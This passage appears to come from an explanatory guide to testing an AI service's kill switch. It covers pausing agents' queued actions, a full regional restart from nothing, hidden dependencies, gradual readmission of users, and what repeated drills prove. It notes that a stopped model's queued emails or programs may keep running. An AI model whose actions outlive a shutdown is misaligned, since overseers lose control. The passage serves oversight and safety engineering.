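Stopping the model may not stop every action it has requested. An agent can queue an email for the next morning or start a program on a customer's computer. The inventory should therefore include every queue and outside tool an agent can use, and the stop command has to pause the queues.

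With 1 percent of traffic, the drill would catch only about one real payment in the gap, so engineers should add thousands of simulated bookings that pay a dummy bank. They then compare the bank's records with their own. The drill passes only if every payment appears exactly once in both.

### Starting 1,000 servers from nothing

In the last step, engineers switch East off completely and start it again. The company agrees the changes in power use with the utility beforehand, because a large site can disturb the grid when its demand drops or returns. Engineers keep East's links to the other regions blocked, so that it has to start without them.

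Each of East's 1,000 servers needs one terabyte (TB) of model weights, and East's storage system can deliver one terabyte a second in total:

1,000 servers × 1 TB / (1 TB per second) = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

This is the minimum. The servers also have to prepare their chips and run trial requests before they can answer anyone.

The order of loading matters even though the total time does not change. If all 1,000 servers load together, each gets a thousandth of the supply and none is ready until the 17 minutes are over. Suppose each server's network connection can carry 12.5 gigabytes a second. At that speed a server loads its weights in 80 seconds, and the store can supply 80 servers at once. If engineers start 80 at a time, the first group has its weights after 80 seconds, and half the region, which is enough for East's normal peak, has them after about eight minutes.

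A hidden dependency could make a restart of the whole service much slower. For example, East and West might have no complete copy of the weights and fetch them from North. If East alone restarts with its links open, North can supply it in the expected 17 minutes, and the drill appears to succeed. If all three regions restart together after a government order, North's store must send 3,000 terabytes to 3,000 servers, which takes 50 minutes. Blocking the links during the drill would reveal the dependency, because East could not load the model.

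Engineers should then let users back gradually. If caches normally answer 95 percent of database reads, empty caches would multiply the database's load by 20. If the company first admits 5 percent of users, the database starts at about its normal load, and more users can follow as the caches fill. The classifier has to be working before any users return.

### How much a successful drill proves

A kill switch that works once may fail the next time. If each stop fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A year of successful monthly drills is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 22 percent, which would still give a company a 5 percent chance of passing all twelve.

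The real chance of failure also changes from month to month, as engineers repair faults and add new products. A regulator would learn more from a list of the faults found in each drill, with evidence from the next drill that the repairs worked, than from a count of successful drills. If a company reports no faults, its drill may have been too easy.

An independent verifier could make the evidence stronger by choosing the date, region and model version, and telling only the few people who keep the drill safe. A company that makes those choices itself can avoid the region it is worried about.
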